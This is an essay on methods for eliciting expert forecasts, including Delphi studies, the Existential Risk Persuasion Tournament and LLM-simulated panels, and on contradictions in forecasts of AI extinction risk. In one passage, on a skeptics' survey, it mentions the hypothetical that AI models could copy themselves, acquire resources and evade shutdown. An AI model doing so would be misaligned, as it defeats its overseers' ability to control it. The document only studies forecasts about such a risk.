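The target dates of many 1964 forecasts have passed. The automation panel's final range for the IQ machine ended in 2000, but nothing like it existed then. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. It also expected 8 billion by 2100. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had almost reached that figure 80 years early. The panel's entire quartile range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth, and its first and last forecasts hardly differed. Its members mostly agreed with each other and were wrong in the same direction.

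A few wrong forecasts show that agreement among experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts share the same assumptions, but they don't show that Delphi is worse than the alternatives.

In *Delphi Critique* (1975), the best-known attack on the method, Harold Sackman of RAND argued that Delphi studies ignored basic standards of questionnaire design and testing, and that the agreement they produced could come from pressure to conform. Defenders such as Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had mostly shown that people ran Delphi studies badly, not that the method was bad. The reply is fair, but Sackman's point about testing still applies to any AI panel whose members haven't agreed on what HLMI means.

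Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that met and talked freely in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured methods. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differed from the original in important ways, including the participants' expertise and the kind of feedback they got, so a panel of specialists forecasting AI in 2050 might do better or worse than the groups in these experiments.

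The results on conformity are less encouraging. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported an experiment within a Delphi survey about goals for a school of education. Participants initially rated one goal below average. The researchers then told them, falsely, that the group had rated it highly. In the next round, participants rated it well above average, although they had seen only the false group rating and no new argument.

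Gordon and Helmer acknowledge that panelists feel a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than they would in a meeting, and they propose research to separate its effect from that of good arguments. They also discuss the objection that medians are unfair to a lone dissenter who may be right. They answer that the dissenter can state his reasons, so the panel rejects his view only if he fails to justify it. They admit that in their study they should have pressed harder for those reasons and let others criticize them.

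Later work by Rowe and Wright suggests that sharing reasons would have been worthwhile. In a 1996 experiment, people who saw each other's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only group figures, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. An AI panel that wants coherent forecasts should therefore probably send back fewer medians and more arguments, even though the answers may then converge more slowly. The 2022 persuasion tournament went much further and had participants debate for months.

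*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that long-range forecasts are often bound to be inaccurate, and that their value lies in helping planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. By this standard, contradictions deserve attention even when nobody can check the forecasts for decades. Disagreement about when machines will match people at every task is genuine uncertainty, except for the avoidable part that comes from reading "every task" in two different ways.

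### Recent panels on AI

Researchers still use Delphi for questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues that covers 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024. But many Delphi panels don't give dates or probabilities, so their answers can't contain the kinds of contradiction discussed here. Some panels rate how important or desirable something is, and others aim to bring out opposing views instead of a forecast.

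Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* to have experts decide what people who study AI forecasting should work on. The experts made no forecasts, unlike those in the 2018 survey that Gruetzemacher had led at three AI conferences.

Fifteen of the 32 invited experts took part. In the first round, they answered four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority. The four facilitators merged similar replies, grouped them by theme and returned the summary for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

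An expert who rates one topic 5 and a related topic 2 doesn't violate any law of probability, so a consistency check could detect little. The experts also rated each topic only once, so the study can't show whether feedback changes forecasts.

The agenda bears on questionnaire design. One of the experts' top priorities was finding ways to validate forecasts when only some of them have come due. Consistency checks can help because they don't depend on outcomes. Other priorities were making forecasts useful for decisions and judging the quality of measures of AI performance. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues also say that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified, with an outcome that people can judge unambiguously. The experts considered statistical methods more promising overall than human judgment, but they thought combining the two could be quite useful.

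The 1964 and 1973 Delphi studies asked for dates, while the 2020 study asked for research priorities and no forecasts.

Some newer designs drop separate rounds. In a real-time Delphi, people answer online, immediately see an updated summary, and can return to it as often as they like. Calleo and Pilla (2025) combined this format with generative AI. The real-time format removes the two-month wait that Gordon and Helmer blamed for some of their dropouts. It also gives the first people to answer more influence, because everyone who comes later sees their numbers.

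To keep first answers independent, the software could hide the group figures until a person has given a full set of forecasts and looked at any conflicts between them.

### Language models as panelists

Other researchers have replaced the experts with language models. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses a simulated panel to explore how generative AI might develop. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had language models play Delphi experts and give probabilities.

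A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case for the claim that an AI model can't give much help to cybercriminals. The argument rests on many smaller claims, and someone has to judge how likely each is to be true. Barrett and colleagues argue that outsiders can reproduce and inspect a simulated panel's judgments more easily than human opinions.

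They then worked out what the small claims imply for the whole. If a fragment has seven independent parts that must all be true, 95% confidence in the result requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

As with the steps of an attack in SaferAI's model, human panelists could easily miss what their separate answers imply. If they agree on 95% for each of the seven parts, the whole argument has only a 70% chance of holding, but they won't see this from feedback on the separate parts.

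A simulated panel avoids fatigue and dropout and costs little to rerun, but it can give the same wrong answer each time. Models trained on much the same text are also likely to make the same errors, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. Simulated panels also can't replace AI researchers in a survey of what those researchers believe.

Simulated panels could still be useful for testing a questionnaire before any expert sees it, since experts may be willing to give five hours only once. A team could run hundreds of panels on the same linked questions, give some panels group medians, others reasons, and others their own implied forecasts, and count the contradictions after each round. The results might not carry over to people, but they could help the team choose which designs to try with human experts.

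## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: months of argument and revision

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters argue directly with each other for four months, instead of sending them summaries as in a Delphi survey. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest in nuclear war, biology, climate change or long-run risks in general.

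### Four stages

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with different fields mixed together, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the institute merged these into teams of both superforecasters and experts, which argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

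At every stage, participants explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. The institute spent about six months writing definitions, which ran to as many as three pages per question. These should have prevented some of the misunderstandings that may explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

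The institute used a proper scoring rule to reward accuracy on the short-run questions, and set money aside to pay people in 2024 and 2030. People can't wait until 2100 to be paid, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions. People gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer their predictions were. Karger describes an earlier test with 1,500 members of the public, in which people who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

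Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward coherence. Group medians can contradict each other, as in the Delphi example with two routes to HLMI, and someone who predicted them perfectly would earn the top reward for an incoherent set of answers. The rewards also applied only to predictions of other people's forecasts, whereas the published results mostly use people's own long-run forecasts, which were not rewarded.

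There were also cash prizes for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations.

### Questions that could expose a contradiction

Many of the questions were nested, so each person's answers had to follow a certain order to be consistent. Hadshar gives the final medians in a post written with the institute. "Extinction" includes any fall in the world population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of people within five years.

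| By the end of | AI extinction, superforecasters | AI extinction, AI experts | AI catastrophe, superforecasters | AI catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction from any cause, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% | 1% |

The numbers in each column have to rise or stay level, and AI extinction can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. It also can't be much more likely than an AI catastrophe, since nearly every way of killing almost everyone would kill 10% of people within five years. The medians meet all these conditions.

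They reveal little about individuals, because the forecasts behind them varied so widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reanalyses the individual answers as annual risks. Converted back to the whole period up to 2100, the middle 90% of forecasts for AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. That range excludes forecasts of exactly zero, which the reanalysis calls "nonsensical". It would be incoherent for the same person to give zero for extinction from any cause and anything higher for AI, but a zero isn't incoherent on its own.

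Karger and Hadshar describe analysis of the results, but neither mentions the platform refusing or flagging answers in an impossible order, or anyone asking forecasters to reconcile them. The zeros in the data suggest that the form accepted at least some answers that a soft check would have flagged.

Such a check could also have covered totals. Hadshar notes that the institute asked for the total risk separately instead of calculating it from the individual risks. For extinction by 2050, the superforecasters' medians were 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear war and 0.0014% for natural causes such as asteroids. The institute asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and those medians came to 0.012% for the whole period up to 2100. These medians add up to about 0.05%, but the median for extinction from any cause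 by 2050 was 0.3%.

Someone who gave all these answers would have to think that about four fifths of the risk comes from something else. That is possible, and medians don't have to add up even when each person's forecasts do. But showing each person the sum next to their total would have revealed who had an unnamed danger in mind and who had picked two small numbers on different pages.

### A conflict about advanced AI

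Another possible contradiction involves dates. The tournament asked when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist. Karger reports answers of 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the survey afterwards asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The medians were 6% for the AI experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The same respondents' unconditional medians in the tournament were 2% and 0.225%.

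Suppose Nora gave the AI experts' answers, and by "2046" she meant that advanced AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then. Her chance of AGI by 2070 should then be at least 50%. With her conditional forecast of 6%, the risk from AGI by 2070 alone is at least 0.5 × 6% = 3%, more than her unconditional 2%. The superforecasters' medians conflict even more, since their conditional 1% gives 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%, over twice their unconditional 0.225%.

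Nora might have a good answer, because the later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. She may expect a system with the listed capabilities by 2046 but doubt that it could fully replace human labor. Her forecasts are consistent if she gives AGI in this stronger sense at most a one-in-three chance by 2070.

The forecasts about growth make this explanation more plausible. The superforecasters gave a 2–3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the AI experts gave 25%. The later survey also asked how likely extinction would be if growth that fast occurs by 2070. Multiplying those answers (1% and 3%) by the chance of such growth gives results well below the unconditional forecasts. Many forecasters apparently expected very capable AI without such rapid growth. But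 the conditional questions came after the debate ended, so nobody could discuss how they fitted with the dates.

### How far the forecasts moved

Karger reports that the AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% before the discussions to 3% afterward, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

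Both groups became less worried, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' view, and the gap narrowed only because the experts moved further. Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash". He says the narrowing was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he doesn't put much weight on it. News about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts as much as their teammates did.

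Dropout makes the change harder to interpret. The institute reports that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. That leaves about 72 superforecasters, yet Hadshar's medians for AI risk cover 88, so the final medians seem to include old forecasts from people who had left. (Her post swaps the sizes of the two groups, but her tables have them right.) Including these unrevised forecasts could hide some convergence, whereas dropout in a Delphi study can exaggerate it. Karger agrees that dropout is a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he thinks those who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much.

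Engagement also varied among the people who stayed. Karger followed the discussions and found some excellent and others childish. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. More useful conversations began when someone pointed out a fact the other person had overlooked. Some participants wrote later that they were tired by the time the mixed teams formed, that comment threads didn't suit such complicated arguments, and that they would have preferred calls.

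Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that neither side persuaded the other because both may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, rather than weighing the clues impartially. Looking for confirmation is easier when the outcome is too distant to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

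Outcomes haven't settled the argument either. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-run questions had resolved, and the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that forecasters' accuracy was not correlated with their beliefs about existential risk.

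### More coherent or better informed?

Four months of discussion might have made people's forecasts more coherent. Writing out reasons for a 2050 forecast and a 2100 forecast gives people a chance to compare the two, and a teammate may notice a conflict they missed. But the teams existed to explore differences between people, so teammates would not challenge someone whose forecast of AI risk exceeded their forecast of total risk if both numbers were close to the team's.

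The institute could use data it already has to check whether arguing made people more coherent. It would need to compare how many people gave answers that broke a rule in the first stage and at the end, using only those who took part in both. Karger and Hadshar don't report this comparison, so the tournament provides no evidence that arguing helped.

There is better evidence that long discussion helps people understand a disagreement. The institute followed the tournament with a project on AI alone, in which 11 people worried about the risk and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading and talking, partly in video calls. At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. Karger reports that the groups converged very little, but he thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end.

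When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the skeptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things might go wrong. A survey that asked only about outcomes by 2100 would not have shown this, even if its answers were coherent.

The project also asked people how they would change their forecast if some event happened by 2030, and how they would change it if the event didn't happen. These answers are easy to check for coherence, because a forecast has to equal the probability-weighted average of what it might become. For example, skeptics gave about a 1% chance that independent testers would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They said this would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it doesn't happen, their forecast should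 therefore fall to about 0.091%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%. A skeptic who answered 0.05% would be inconsistent, and a form could flag this immediately.

### From one in 20 to one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed the public, using a sample of 912 college graduates, and found a much bigger inconsistency than any in the tournament. When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These numbers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger says he wondered at first whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

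The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different answer format. People first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

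No check within either survey would have caught this, because the answers all shifted together. The AI risk is smaller than the total risk in both formats, as it should be, and makes up 40% of it when the answers are in percentages and 50% in the other format. Rules about dates would miss the shift too, because risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can all shrink by a factor of 100,000 and stay in order.

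A survey needs both formats to detect the effect. Researchers can give each format to a separate random group, as AI Impacts does with its two kinds of timeline question, or give both to the same people. With the second design, they could also ask people to reconcile their answers. Someone who answered 5% and then 1 in 15 million could be shown that 5% means 1 in 20 and asked which answer was closer to their view. Karger doesn't mention the institute showing people their two answers.

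Neither format is clearly the right one. The second survey both changed the format and added examples, so the results can't show which change mattered more. In later work, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely", not a specific number. Percentages can instead lead to estimates that are too high, since 1% sounds small to people who rarely think about anything less probable.

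Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. One guess is not proof, but it shows how the institute could test question formats on rare events with known frequencies before using them to ask about extinction.

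As of that interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because both groups are more used to small probabilities and many of the experts had thought about these risks for years. Even if it were a thousand times smaller, it would still be larger than the disagreement between the two groups. In 2025, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* used the result to argue that wording can distort forecasts. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the result showed a problem with measuring very low probabilities more than with wording in general, and that LEAP now includes tests of framing. A good test would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning people to four groups, which would answer in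 either percentages or "1 in X", with or without the examples.

### A small pilot on faster AI research

In 2025, the institute and METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that a two-year period would have as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They first answered unconditionally, then assuming various results from tests of AI's research skills.

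The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Conditional on AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that this condition resolves most of the disagreement between the groups. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians for such events were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%.

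METR doesn't mention checking for conflicting answers, but the questions would have allowed it. The experts thought faster progress would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Anyone who believes this and puts the overall chance of faster progress at 20% can't put the chance of the panel agreeing above 40%, because half of any higher number exceeds 20%. Asking for the probability of each condition would make this easy to test.

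The written reasons showed that most of the experts assumed progress at triple speed would mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split. Some of the disagreement about consequences may therefore come from people imagining different scenarios, which is again a problem that arithmetic couldn't reveal. METR rightly treats the results as suggestive because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

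### What four months cost

Karger estimates that the tournament took each participant about 50 hours, roughly six times as long as the 2026 economic survey. Few people will give that much time to a subject that doesn't already interest them. About 500 applied, and he calls the group of experts a convenience sample. According to the institute's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

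Self-selection could have biased the forecasts in either direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they didn't think the risks were serious. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed out, preferring to spend the time reducing the risks.

People who spend weeks in a team with others like themselves before meeting the other side may come to defend their team's position, and one participant suspected that this had made both sides more stubborn. The prizes could have had a similar effect, since teammates decided which arguments deserved money. Assigning people to teams at random from the start would have been a useful comparison.

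Karger would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute went back to surveying about 100 experts without a long online discussion. Because the forecasts had changed so little over four months, he thinks the initial ones are worth collecting on their own.
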